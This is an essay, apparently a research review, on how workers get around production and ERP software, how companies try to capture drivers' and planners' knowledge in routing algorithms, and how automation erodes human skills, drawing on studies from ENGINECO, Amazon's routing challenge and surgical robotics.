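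At ENGINECO the planner noticed the false entry and knew whom to call. Voß and colleagues don't report whether the records were corrected afterwards. A program that calculates defect rates might have used the figure as it was. It also helped that the false entry was so big. If the control room had marked ten filters as faulty every week, the number would have looked like ordinary scrap, and probably nobody would have called.

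### Repairs that keep the data right

One of the developers who looked after the control host told the researchers that such a complex system will always have flaws, and that a user who has to work with it will find a way around them. The plant keeps running, but "only if the user really wants to work with it". If a driver loses patience and moves a box by forklift, the recorded location may be wrong from then on. Reporting the fault instead lets the developers carry out the missing step by hand, keep the data correct, and perhaps install a fix the next day.

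Workers can use a workaround and still keep the software's records accurate. When the overhead monorail failed to register engines for over two hours one afternoon, the control room had 25 engines taken off the line under an emergency procedure. Forklift drivers put them down at places where they could enter each engine's new location in the control host. Another day, a box of parts arrived empty, so a worker left a note for a colleague and booked 64 parts out of the inventory, which made the record more accurate.

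The tower case falls in between, because the staff worked through the system, as the developer wanted, but entered a false reason. A separate code for "tower offline" that triggered the same deliveries would have kept the production line supplied without affecting the quality figures.

The plant made a similar change to how it marked engines for audit. The control room had discovered that marking a finished engine for audit was an easy way to send it to the audit area for any other work it needed, so the mark no longer reliably showed which engines were there to be audited. Voss describes how the developers first added a text field where staff could explain why they had sent the engine, and later replaced the mark with a list of reasons. This made the workaround an ordinary function of the software, and the record again showed why engines were sent.

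The developer had an interest in people using his software, but the distinction seems right. It depends on somebody being available to make the repair. ENGINECO's outside IT supplier kept operators and developers in the plant. Where the software team is in another city and a fix takes six months, a shift manager who reports the fault still has to keep the line running until the fix arrives.

### Room between the systems

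Voß and colleagues argue that the staff could step in partly because the ERP system and the control host were only loosely coupled, exchanging information at certain points but otherwise running separately. Once the ERP system handed over a package of orders, it locked them, so the sales department could no longer change them. The plant could then decide what to build first, hold an engine back, or wait for a part.

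The gap also let parts arrive outside the normal stock control. One shift book entry records 238 pistons received "in advance". Occasionally somebody gave a truck driver a few light parts to bring to the control room. This was much faster than the automated route, but it took staff time and left the records wrong until somebody updated them. The researchers argue that tighter coupling might have made such interventions impossible or more work.

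That is plausible, though they had no tightly coupled plant to compare it with. A drawback of loose coupling is that the records have more opportunity to stop matching what is on the floor. A control room worker once found an engine in the plant's storage area that, according to the system, had gone to the customer long before. It had loose screws and missing parts. A tighter connection helps when the first entry is right, but it wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, since a false entry in one system would have reached the others sooner.

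### Fields with a second meaning

ERP systems are a strong test of whether staff can work around software, because companies often buy them to make everyone work the same way. Boudreau and Robey (2005), in *Enacting Integrated Information Technology*, studied one in a large government agency. Staff at first avoided the system as much as they could, then later used it in ways its designers hadn't intended.

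A table in *A Temporally Situated Self-Agency Theory of Information Technology Reinvention* (Nevo, Nevo and Pinsonneault, 2016) lists several of these workarounds. The system was meant for entering data as things happened, but staff saved up their entries and typed them in batches, as they had with the old system. They got around the security feature that logged them off when they were inactive. They kept printing records that the agency wanted to keep electronically. And because they couldn't change the amount on a line of a purchase order, they added another line. If a $1,000 line should have been $1,200, for example, an extra $200 line corrects the total, but anyone counting lines will count one purchase as two.

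Not all workarounds reflect knowledge that the designers lacked. One user recorded credit card payments in a field meant for a statistical code, to get around an apparent gap in the system. Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, suggests that there was no gap and that users didn't know where the information belonged. According to Robey's 2003 summary of the research, formal training had been ineffective, and people made up for it by improvising and learning from each other. Someone who learns this way may mistake a colleague's workaround for the official procedure.

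Alter reviewed more than 300 articles to work out how workarounds come about. He defines a workaround broadly, as a change people make in how they work to get past an obstacle to a goal, whether the organization's or their own. They see the obstacle, think of ways around it, weigh the drawbacks, benefits and risks, and then pick one or give up. Their knowledge limits the workarounds they can think of, and who is watching affects which ones they dare to try.

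The consequences of a workaround can be local or can reach other parts of the organization, which helps explain the tower. The control room benefited from a running line, while a planner elsewhere had to deal with the false defect figures. Someone can weigh the consequences honestly and still miss the largest one. Call center staff who sold insurance had to fill in certain fields before they could give a customer a price, a rule meant to make customer data complete. Some staff typed in dummy data so they could give the caller a quote, which left the company with customer records that were complete but false.

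Stricter rules can make this worse. In one study Alter cites, a quality control group demanded project forms before people could fill them in accurately, so people entered invalid data to buy time. The study concluded that tighter control may produce more workarounds and more false data. If overrides fall after a company switches to hard enforcement, that is therefore not proof that its staff now agree with the software, since some who disagree may be entering false data instead.

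Alter built his theory to fit the examples he had collected, so, as he acknowledges, those examples can't be used to test it. Workarounds that somebody noticed are also overrepresented in the literature, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all workarounds leave false data behind.

### The spreadsheet beside the system

People can also leave the official record unchanged and keep a better one themselves. ENGINECO's control room had ordinary office software alongside its control systems, and for a time its shift book was an Excel file. Staff scheduled trucks on a paper form, which they left on an otherwise empty desk so that anyone could pick it up when a driver phoned. Voss argues that large systems often work only because people supplement them with such spreadsheets and bits of paper.

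Alter calls such private records shadow systems and reports that they are hard to get rid of. One firm removed many of them when it installed ERP, but they later reappeared in its business units. At a community college, many staff counted by hand to check the computer's figures, and Alter mentions similar double-checking in inventory control and production planning. Planners who disregard MRP proposals, like those Fransoo and Wiers studied, need somewhere else to work out their plans, and a spreadsheet is an obvious choice.

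Unlike a false entry, a private spreadsheet does damage by keeping a correct figure out of the shared system. Suppose a planner notices that bottle caps now take three weeks to arrive, and she changes the figure in her spreadsheet but not in the ERP system, where it is still two. Her orders go out on time, so nobody has a reason to correct the official figure. When she goes on holiday, her replacement uses the ERP system and the caps arrive a week late.

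Critics of shadow systems point out that their data often contradict the company's and may be insecure, and one pair of writers compared them to "pernicious vines". The critics have a point, because at most one of three planners can be right if their spreadsheets list different caps. The evidence here is thin because these accounts don't compare the files' accuracy with the official system's. They show only that people keep such files and go back to them.

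### When success hides a shortage

A workaround can hide a fault even when all the recorded figures are accurate. For *The Problem with Workarounds is that They Work*, Morrison (2009) spent 20 months studying another engine plant, owned by an American maker of recreational vehicles. The plant was trying to adopt lean manufacturing, in which production workers help to redesign their own work. The workers' ideas created work for engineers and maintenance staff, but the plant had too few of both, and it took a month to get lines painted on the floor.

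The engineers were supposed to work out each change with the production workers. This was slow, since operators on different shifts might disagree about where a machine should stand. Under pressure, the engineers increasingly made the changes alone.

Suppose 100 jobs come in each week and the engineers have 80 hours to do them. Each job takes an hour when engineers and production workers do it together, so they finish 80 jobs and the backlog grows by 20. If the engineers work alone, each job takes 48 minutes and they finish all 100. A manager who looks at the backlog will conclude that the plant has enough engineers. But the production workers have learned less about the new process, so their later ideas may be worse and working together will still be slow.

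In the first group to try the new methods, the share of finished parts with enough stock rose from 70% to 94%. The group presented its progress to the plant's managers in 23 slides. Its request for more support staff took up one bullet point and less than two minutes of a half-hour meeting. The managers were so impressed that they had the group repeat the presentation to others in the company. By the time senior executives saw it, the presentation had grown to 42 slides and no longer included the request. Some months later, the plant had abandoned some of the new practices and performance had fallen.

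According to Morrison, each success made the shortage look less urgent, and pride in coping made people less willing to ask for help. Hospitals seem to have a similar culture. ECRI's *Reporting and second-order problem solving can turn short-term fixes into long-term remedies* notes that healthcare praises people who get around a faulty system and often treats asking for help as a weakness.

I doubt that concealment is the whole story at the engine plant, though.

 

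The team often raised the shortage, and managers knew about it. One production manager told Morrison that there would never be enough maintenance staff to respond to every operator's idea, so people would have to make choices. That position is defensible, but the workarounds made the drawbacks of those choices hard to see.

### Following every instruction

Workers sometimes stop using workarounds on purpose. In a work-to-rule, they follow their instructions exactly, and output falls. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes a long dispute at Caterpillar, the American maker of construction machinery. Workers gave up the faster methods they had developed on the job and went back to the engineers' procedures, knowing that this would slow the work and lower its quality.

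The lost output is only a rough measure of how much the company depends on informal judgement. If output falls from 100 machines to 80, the difference may overstate that dependence, because workers in a dispute want output to fall. Written instructions always leave something to the reader, as Polanyi pointed out, and an angry reader can choose the slowest interpretation. Some of the faster methods may also have skipped checks that were there for a reason. But the difference may also understate the dependence, because people can't switch off all their skill. A welder with 20 years' experience who follows the manual to the letter will still weld better than a beginner with the same manual.

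So a work-to-rule is good evidence that the written procedures are not enough to keep normal output going, but a poor measure of how far they fall short. Ill will does not complicate the comparison with ENGINECO, where following the original rule about buildable engines would at times have stopped the plant even if everyone had wanted it to run. Voss inferred this from the shortage of crankcases rather than from a trial.

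### Shortcuts, slack and disabled alarms

Many workarounds have little to do with keeping production going. Alter describes workers in a compulsory training course who kept hitting the return key to get back to work or go home earlier. In other workplaces, one person logged on and colleagues used the same session, which saved time but made the records of who had done what inaccurate.

Some workarounds hide poor performance or bring in money. In one company, first-line managers helped salespeople decide whether to report a sale now or in the next quarter, so that everyone looked good to senior management. When hospitals in two New England states began to be paid by diagnosis, the share of certain stroke patients given the more severe, better-paid diagnosis rose from 28% to 72%. Some of the new diagnoses may have been more accurate, but the patients probably had not become so much sicker just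 as the payments changed.

A false entry made to keep a line running can look the same as one made to hide slack. If a manager records 20 cases as damaged, the stock record doesn't show whether she expected more customers or had let the cases spoil. Honest staff therefore have a reason to prefer an open override, if they have one, and the company has a reason to offer it.

The most serious objection concerns safety, because some obstacles are there to make people stop. In a study of nursing homes that Alter quotes, the ordering system blocked excessive doses of medicine. Staff got around the block by entering several smaller doses of the same drug instead of discussing the order with the pharmacist or the doctor. They may have thought of the block as one more software problem, but somebody needed to check the order. At an AT&T switching station that served New York's airports, staff had disabled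 warning alarms because of false alarms. This was one of several errors that turned a manageable power failure into one that grounded flights for 85,000 passengers.

Temporary fixes can also stay in use after they are no longer needed. In one factory, engineers set up a manual workaround while they sorted out problems with a new grinding machine. The operators got used to the workaround and wouldn't let the engineers remove it, so the factory never got the full benefit of the machine.

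Banning workarounds would not remove the obstacles that cause them. Koppel and colleagues, whose 2008 study Alter cites, examined barcode systems that check whether a hospital patient is getting the right medicine. They found 15 types of workaround, such as sticking copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs or nurses' belt rings, which defeats the purpose of scanning the patient. They also found 31 types of cause, including missing wristbands, smudged barcodes, failing batteries and emergencies. A hospital can forbid the copied barcodes, but patients will still need medicine when a scanner's battery dies. The hospital also has to replace the batteries, and it may not find out that they are failing if the record shows every scan as successful.

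## Turning workers' knowledge into data

When software lacks something the staff know, a company can try to add it. Interviews capture only part of it, so companies and researchers also record what experienced people do and look for patterns. Amazon's AutoFlow began with planners' spreadsheets, and Alibaba's packing software improved by predicting when packers would switch boxes. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, making local knowledge transferable in this way strengthens the case for central control.

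Delivery routing is a good test because companies record the order in which drivers make their stops, and that order can be compared with the quickest route, which mathematicians know how to compute.

### What the shortest route leaves out

Finding the quickest way to visit a list of stops is called the traveling salesman problem. A van's daily list is short enough that a computer can solve the problem exactly, despite its reputation for being hard. Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, did so for 1,107 real Amazon routes, in an average of 142 seconds each.

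The calculation starts from a table of travel times between stops, which may put two shops three minutes apart even when the second doesn't open for another hour or the only place to park is around the corner. According to MIT's *3 Questions*, route planners used to estimate where a driver could stop safely, and their tools often made blanket assumptions because nobody had data on each stop. Amazon Science's *Amazon, MIT team up to add driver know-how to delivery-routing models* acknowledges that drivers also know which roads are hard to navigate and which stops go well together.

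A quick route can also be dangerous. According to *When to Match* (2026), drivers often avoid zigzagging across busy streets, even where that would be the shortest path, because of the risk of an accident. Amazon's app combines nearby addresses into "group stops", where the driver parks once and delivers on foot. Drivers in several US states told Vice that these stops included addresses on both sides of busy roads (*Amazon’s Cost Saving Routing Algorithm Makes Drivers Walk Into Traffic*). One Florida driver described crossing highways with speed limits of 50 to 60 miles an hour, often at night.

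Amazon denied that drivers frequently ran across such roads. A spokesperson said the system prioritizes deliveries on the same side of the street "unless the road is safe to cross." The drivers' accounts are good evidence that the crossings happened, but they don't show how often. Both sides could be right if the system had the correct rule but wrong information about some roads. UPS told Vice that its drivers deliver to the odd-numbered side of a street, turn once, and then deliver to the even-numbered side. A company can adopt that rule without studying anyone's driving.

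### Amazon's challenge to copy its drivers

In 2021 Amazon and MIT held the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, a competition with $175,000 in prizes. Entrants had to predict the order in which experienced drivers would visit their stops, rather than find the quickest route. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which came from routes that Amazon drivers completed in 2018 in Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. Entrants got 6,112 routes to learn from, averaging 148 stops each, and Amazon kept another 3,072 for scoring.

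Amazon rated the quality of each route as high, medium or low, using measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity, but it didn't publish the formula. It rated 2,718 of the training routes high, 3,292 medium and 102 low. It rated all the routes used for scoring high.

The score combined two measures of how much a predicted route differed from the driver's. One compared the positions of the stops in the two sequences, and the other also accounted for the travel time between stops. A perfect copy scored 0, and a random order scored about 0.9.

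Cook and colleagues won the $100,000 first prize by adding rules inferred from the drivers' routes to an ordinary route optimizer. Amazon divides its delivery areas into zones with codes such as A-2.1D. The quickest route often left a zone and returned to it later, while drivers usually finished one zone before starting the next. The team therefore added a large penalty to the travel time between stops in different zones, so that the optimizer would finish each zone before leaving it.

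Next, the program predicted the order of the zones. For each new route, it searched for a past route from the same depot with many of the same zones, favoring higher-rated routes. If the earlier driver had visited one zone before another, the program penalized the reverse order.

The order of the codes also followed a pattern. One driver went through A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, then came back through A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C, like someone mowing a lawn. The team turned this pattern into more rules. The optimizer then searched for improvements by removing three or four links from a route and reconnecting the pieces. It kept a change only if it shortened the route without increasing the penalty for broken rules.

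Cook and colleagues later measured the effect of each kind of rule on the 1,107 high-rated routes without failed deliveries:

| Route | Score (lower is closer to the driver's) |
|---|---|
| Quickest route | 0.070 |
| Finishing each zone before the next | 0.049 |
| Also copying zone order from a similar past route | 0.032 |
| Also using the patterns in the zone codes | 0.020 |
| Using the driver's actual zone order, known in advance | 0.005 |

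The driver's route therefore differed from the quickest one mostly in how the driver moved between zones. The winning entry in the competition scored 0.0248, ahead of 0.0353 for second place and 0.0391 for third.

### Whose knowledge did the winners copy?

The zones were Amazon's, and the company also gave drivers a computed route, which they could adjust. Amazon didn't release those routes, so Cook and colleagues couldn't tell how much of what their program recovered, including the mowing pattern, came from the drivers' choices and how much came from Amazon's planning.

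The third-placed entry makes the second explanation more plausible. Arslan and Abay (2021), in *Data-driven Vehicle Routing in Last Mile Delivery*, used only travel times and zone codes. They had noticed that 85.2% of consecutive stops were in the same zone. Their program had no learning phase. It left travel times within a zone unchanged, multiplied those between closely related zones by 10, and multiplied most others by 100. If a program using a few fixed multipliers based on Amazon's codes can come third, a good score doesn't require much knowledge of parking or traffic.

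The winners couldn't have learned much about particular streets, because few stops or streets appeared more than once in the data. They had little evidence of drivers' preferences, such as always parking behind a certain shop. Cook and colleagues suggest that larger data sets with repeated visits could capture such preferences.

The drivers' routes took 12.9% more travel time than the quickest ones. That is about 23 minutes a day, or 9.5 seconds for each of roughly 147 stops. A driver who saved ten seconds a stop on parking, walking and finding parcels would more than make up the difference. But the data include only the planned time for serving each package, so they can't show whether drivers saved that time.

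Copying drivers can also mean copying their lapses. Some customers had asked for delivery within certain hours. Cook and colleagues estimated that the drivers missed 647 of these time windows on the 1,107 routes, nearly as many as a program that ignored the windows. When the team made its own program respect the windows, the program's score got worse, though a company that cared about punctuality would presumably prefer that version.

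### Drivers' routes as a limit on the optimizer

A company doesn't have to choose between copying the driver and ignoring her. Dieter, Caron and Schryen, in *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing*, first use machine learning to predict the route a driver would take. They then look for the cheapest route that differs from the prediction by no more than a set amount. If T is a possible route, D the predicted one and δ the permitted difference, the problem is to

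minimize cost(T), subject to difference(T, D) ≤ δ.

If δ is zero, the software reproduces the prediction. As δ grows, the result approaches the ordinary optimum.

One way to measure the difference is to count how many stops appear in the same order in both routes. If the prediction is A, B, C, D, E and the software proposes A, C, B, D, E, four of the five stops can stay in order, so the difference is one fifth. A planner who allows differences of up to one fifth would accept the swap if it saved money.

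This works only if the predicted route is worth staying close to. Dieter and colleagues acknowledge that drivers deviate both because they know something useful and because they prefer certain routes. They assume that many drivers share the useful knowledge while their preferences differ, so patterns found across many routes should mostly reflect knowledge. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but some of those patterns could be bad habits that many drivers share.

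### When the drivers' routes are worse

In a student project at MIT, Li and Phillips examined a year of deliveries by a soft drink company in Mexico and the United States. Crews did not follow the planned order of stops on 75% of the 55,525 routes. Those routes were 2.6% longer on average, measured in straight lines between stops.

In the US, 79.8% of routes deviated, but those routes were only 1.7% longer. In Mexico, 45.8% deviated, and those were 12.1% longer. Li and Phillips conclude that the deviations added no economic value. This goes further than their evidence, because a crew that drives an extra kilometer to reach a shop before its lunch break may save a second trip. Still, 12.1% is a lot of extra distance to justify that way.

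They could also predict whether a route would deviate from the plan, with 84% accuracy in the US and 71% in Mexico. The model improved on simple guessing more in Mexico, where always guessing that the crew would follow the plan would be right 54% of the time. In the US, always guessing that the route would deviate would be right about 80% of the time. The most useful predictors were how many postal areas a route covered and where its customers were. These can help a company decide which routes to look into, but they don't show what the crew knew.

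A study of couriers in Shanghai found much larger losses. In *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) analyzed 54,390 routes of 3 to 19 stops, drawn from 1.4 million deliveries. They didn't know what navigation tools the couriers had, so they computed the quickest routes themselves, using travel times predicted from past deliveries. The couriers chose the same next stop as the computed route 47% of the time. By the same predictions, their routes took 91% longer on average than the computed ones. Some very slow routes raised that average, and the median was 54%.

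The couriers seemed to favor the closest stop, even when this made the rest of the route worse. This preference was stronger when they had many parcels left and during the evening rush hour. Under Dieter and colleagues' assumption, a shared habit like this would wrongly count as knowledge. Software that learned from these couriers without checking the results would learn to go to the nearest stop.

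Inexperienced couriers' routes were on average 125% longer than the computed ones, compared with 83% for experienced couriers. But the medians were 55% and 54%, so a typical route was about equally inefficient in both groups, and the inexperienced couriers' higher average came from some very bad routes. The study counted couriers as experienced if they had worked more than 11 days, so it can't show what someone learns about a neighborhood in ten years.

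The size of the losses is also uncertain. The routes the couriers drove took a median of 51% longer than predicted. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul see this as a sign that couriers had no better information about traffic than the model. But it also means the predictions were often too low, and an optimizer tends to choose routes whose times the model has underestimated.

Suppose two routes both actually take 100 minutes, and the prediction for each is independently equally likely to be 80 or 120. The optimizer picks the route with the lower prediction, which will be 80 three times out of four and 90 on average. The predictions for a courier who picks at random will average 100, so the courier will seem to take 11% longer, although the routes are equally fast. With more possible routes, the apparent gap can be larger. This effect may not explain a gap of 54%, but a fair comparison would require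 couriers to drive some of the computed routes.

### Copying the best people instead of the average

Software can learn more selectively when the company can measure who does the job well. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an AI assistant for customer support staff who answered technical questions by chat. The assistant had learned from past conversations and from data on which ones ended well and which staff were top performers. It suggested replies that staff could use, change or ignore.

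The company introduced the assistant gradually, which let the researchers compare staff who had it with those who didn't yet. Among 5,172 people, it raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Less skilled and less experienced staff solved about 30% more problems per hour, and the quality of their work improved. The most skilled and experienced staff became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Staff with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't.

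The researchers also found that weaker staff came to write more like stronger staff, which supports the idea that the assistant was spreading good practice. This is strong evidence that software can pass on some knowledge that nobody wrote down as rules. But chat is unusually well suited to this, because almost everything the worker and the customer exchange is already text. When a driver avoids the usual parking spot because children are playing next to it, the location data shows where the driver parked but not why.

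The small decline among the best staff also matters. Suppose a team has five weaker members who each solve two problems an hour and five stronger ones who each solve three. If the weaker members improve by 30% and the stronger ones don't change, the team goes from 25 problems an hour to 28, a 12% gain. A manager who sees only the total might not notice that the assistant wasn't helping half the team, or that following its suggestions had made some of their answers worse.

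### Newer methods and the missing reasons

Researchers have recently tried to recover rules that people can read and check. In *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) treat each past decision as an attempt to find the best solution to an unknown problem. Their method works backward to estimate what the person was trying to minimize and which rules she tended to follow. Each rule gets a weight, so the model allows for someone breaking it when the gain is large enough.

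On the Amazon data, the method found that drivers grouped zones that shared most parts of their code, then combined those groups into larger ones. A model based only on distance scored about 0.063, where a lower score means a closer match to the drivers' routes. Adding these two rules reduced the score to 0.0573, and learning penalties for traveling between particular zones reduced it to 0.0533. The winning entry of 2021 scored much lower, at 0.0248, but a dispatcher can read the newer method's rules and object to them.

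However, the method can evaluate only rules that somebody has proposed. Holani and colleagues also tested it on an invented factory planner who never made more than five products at one plant. The method recovered that limit because the proposed rules included limits on the number of products.

Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling*, concluded that they couldn't learn directly from four years of final schedules from a Canadian forestry company that runs about 110 log trucks. The company's planners constantly changed the computed schedules but didn't always record the changes. The final schedules also mixed lasting rules, such as a mill that can't take deliveries after a certain hour, with reactions to one-off events, such as a broken truck or a closed road.

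So they asked the planners, who described five kinds of rule they often applied. The researchers added these rules to the computed schedules to create artificial examples of planners' changes, then trained models to recover the rules from the examples. The resulting software followed the rules in every test. With all five rules in force, schedules from its main version cost 1.64% more on average than those from an optimizer given the rules directly. The planners judged the main version's schedules realistic.

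This shows the software can learn such rules from clean examples. But in this case the company had the rules only because somebody had asked, and it could have entered them directly. Learning from records will be more useful once planners mark which of their changes are permanent and which apply only that day.

Software can also learn the consequences of drivers' choices without copying them. *When to Match* uses past deliveries to estimate how long drivers take to serve a set of customers, whatever order they choose. A company can then avoid giving a driver more parcels than she can deliver in a shift, even if it doesn't know why she takes a longer route. *Optimizing delivery for quick commerce factoring qualitative assessment of generated routes* (2025) uses language models to criticize computed routes in India before anyone drives them, which could catch problems that are obvious from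 a map.

None of these methods can determine from a route alone why a driver chose it. A driver may cross a highway on foot because she has too many parcels to deliver before her shift ends, but the crossing may look like a preference. Software trained on her record may then give the next driver the same crossing. The company could prevent this by letting drivers mark stops as unsafe and excluding those stops from the training data.

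### Keeping the knowledge current

Even an accurate record of what drivers know goes out of date when a road closes, a shop changes its hours or the company starts delivering furniture. Suppose drivers have used a loading bay behind a shop on 240 days, and then the owner closes it. Software that counts all past visits equally and follows the majority will keep recommending the bay until drivers have parked elsewhere 241 times. If it counts only the last 20 visits, it will stop recommending the bay after 11. But it will also discard the record of the street market that blocks the front entrance for one week every summer.

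No single memory length suits both the bay closure and the market. If a driver could report the closure, that would solve the problem on the first day, and the software could keep the older record of the market.

Learning from drivers also becomes harder once they follow the software. If nine out of ten drivers accept its routes, nine out of ten new examples mostly repeat its own recommendations, and it may count them as new evidence that those recommendations were right. New drivers who have always followed the app may have little to add. A company can reduce the problem by storing the proposed route beside the one the driver took, asking for a reason when they differ, and regularly letting experienced drivers plan some routes themselves. It would also have to compare the results to separate useful knowledge from habits like those of the Shanghai couriers.

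Turning drivers' knowledge into data takes their time, and it isn't clear who pays for it. The Amazon challenge gave its prizes to the people who built the models, and Merchán and colleagues don't mention any payment to the drivers whose routes they used. Amazon removed the drivers' identities, which protected their privacy but also meant that no outside team could reward a driver whose routes were especially useful. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond raise the same question about support staff, because the best of them supply the examples the AI assistant learns from and gain least from using it.

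Drivers may even lose by sharing what they know. According to Vice, Amazon pays its delivery contractors a fixed rate per route and tries to fit as many deliveries as possible into each one. If a driver shares a shortcut that saves 15 minutes, Amazon may give her 15 more minutes of work for the same pay. Even if she keeps the shortcut to herself, the van's location data may reveal it.

Paying for such facts could be cheap. If a tip about a mailroom saves one minute on each of 250 working days, it saves more than four hours a year. The company could pay the driver for an hour of her time and still save money, provided somebody checks that the tip is true and removes it when the mailroom moves.

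## How the knowledge disappears, and what system outages reveal

When a record of a mailroom or a loading bay goes out of date, a company can ask a driver who knows the route, but after some years of central planning it may no longer have one. People who no longer make a decision get out of practice, and eventually they leave. Their successors have only followed the software's instructions, so they have little to compare them with when they are wrong.

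### Out of practice when something breaks

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation erodes operators' skills in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples from process plants and aircraft. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. A novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching automatic controls may perform like a novice when he has to take over. This usually happens when something has gone wrong and the job is hardest.

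Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too. People learn it by acting and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of the time, and she reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations wouldn't have.

Watching the software is no easier than taking over from it. Even motivated people can't watch for a rare event for much more than half an hour, so a plant needs alarms, and somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a freezer starts to let heat in, the controller runs the compressor harder, and the temperature looks normal until the compressor can't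 keep up.

Bainbridge points out that companies install computers because they make better decisions than operators, then ask the operators to check those decisions. Operators can't redo the calculations in time, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. It isn't clear why that judgement should be reliable if it wasn't good enough to make the decisions.

The argument fits a shop less well than a refinery. A store manager who has to order detergent by hand has hours to count the stock, whereas a plant operator may have only seconds to act. But no alarm sounds when the software places a bad order, so the manager may not find out that she needs to step in.

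Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator. A retailer could similarly have staff order by hand one day in twenty. If manual orders earn a store 4% less profit than the software's, this would cost 0.2% of profit. It would be most useful where the software is most reliable, because frequent faults already give staff practice. About 30 years later, a review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies Bainbridge described persisted.

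### Fifteen minutes in a four-hour operation

Some of the best field evidence on newcomers comes from surgery. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matt Beane spent two years comparing traditional and robotic surgery at five hospitals and interviewed people at 13 more. He watched 94 operations totaling 478 hours, according to his account in SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022).

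Open surgery usually needs four hands, so a trainee has to take part, but a surgeon with a robot can do nearly everything alone. In *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (2020), Beane describes a trainee who will be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes in a four-hour robotic procedure, because the senior surgeon knows the trainee would be slower and make more mistakes. In UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), he says trainees got ten to twenty times less practice in robotic surgery than in open surgery.

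Keeping trainees away from the controls may have been right for each patient, but over years of training it meant that only a minority became competent. Those who did had often specialized early, at the expense of their general training, or rehearsed with simulators and videos. Some looked for departments where the senior surgeons knew less about the robot than they did. These surgeons let the trainees operate more, partly because the surgeons were less able to spot poor work. In April 2026, *Structured Resident Training in Robotic Surgery* (Porterfield, Podolsky and colleagues, 2026) noted that surgeons still had not agreed on a standard way to train residents on robots.

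An investment bank that Callen Anthony studied, which Beane also describes, is a closer parallel to central optimization than the surgical robot, since the surgeon still makes the decisions. Junior analysts at the bank pulled reports from software and passed them to senior partners, who interpreted them. In one group, juniors and seniors ignored this division and worked through the valuations together. This was slower and introduced mistakes that were hard to catch. But the juniors learned the whole process, and the group discovered that software packages the bank had treated as interchangeable sometimes valued the same company billions of dollars apart. Analysts who only passed reports along would have had little chance of noticing this.

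Technology can also give newcomers more practice. In *How can we preserve human ability in the age of machines?*, Beane describes how bomb disposal specialists used to walk up to a device alone while the trainee waited in a truck a hundred meters away. Now a robot goes to the device and both stay in the truck, where the trainee works the controls while the specialist asks questions. The trainee would learn very little if the specialist kept the controller. Beane considers this case an exception, but the idea is easy to copy. For example, a new store manager could write her own order before seeing the software's, and then compare the two.

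### Who is still there after a year

Workplaces lose local knowledge faster when turnover is high. Before the pandemic, Amazon lost about 3% of its hourly workers each week, or roughly 150% a year, almost double the rate in retail and logistics generally, according to The New York Times' *The Amazon That Customers Don’t See* (2021). If everyone were equally likely to leave, about 21% of a given group would remain after a year. The true share was probably higher, because many of those who left were recruits who had lasted only days or weeks.

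Some of this was deliberate. David Niekerk, who built human resources for Amazon's warehouses, said that its founder, Jeff Bezos, did not want an entrenched workforce. Amazon guaranteed workers raises only for their first three years and offered them money to resign. It preferred to hire frontline managers straight out of college. Its Staten Island warehouse promoted 220 of more than 5,000 employees in a year, less than half Walmart's rate. So a manager who disagrees with the software about how to staff a station may never have worked there.

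Central software may make high turnover easier to sustain, because a newcomer can follow it almost at once, but these figures don't show that it drives people away. The short training time also has benefits. Between July and October 2020, Amazon took on 350,000 new workers, which would have been very hard in warehouses where each picker had to learn where items were shelved.

### When good advice erodes shared knowledge

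*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives another reason people might stop learning even if they keep their jobs. In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, which everyone can use, and specific knowledge about the case. A doctor, for example, has to know how a disease works and how this patient is doing. Her effort to understand the patient also teaches her something about the disease, which eventually helps other doctors. But she gains almost nothing from helping them, so she ignores that benefit when deciding how much effort to make.

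AI then supplies the specific knowledge, so the doctor makes better decisions with less effort, but the profession learns less. Unlike the managers in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, she cuts her effort because the advice already gives her most of what she would have learned.

Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely the community can estimate something that keeps changing. Let e be each person's effort, I the number of people who pool what they learn, λ the rate at which effort adds to the pool, and Σ² the amount of change from one period to the next. The next period's stock, X′, is given by

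1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ².

If the stock of general knowledge, X, is 1, people add 1 each period, and Σ² is 0.5, the stock stays at 1. If people permanently add half as much, it falls to 0.86 in the next period and eventually settles at about 0.78. In the full model it falls further, because people with less general knowledge get less value from specific knowledge and so cut their effort again.

Whether this ends in collapse depends on how sharply people reduce their effort to learn when the reward for learning falls. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this response as an elasticity. A 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 19% if the elasticity is 2, and by 41% if it is 5.

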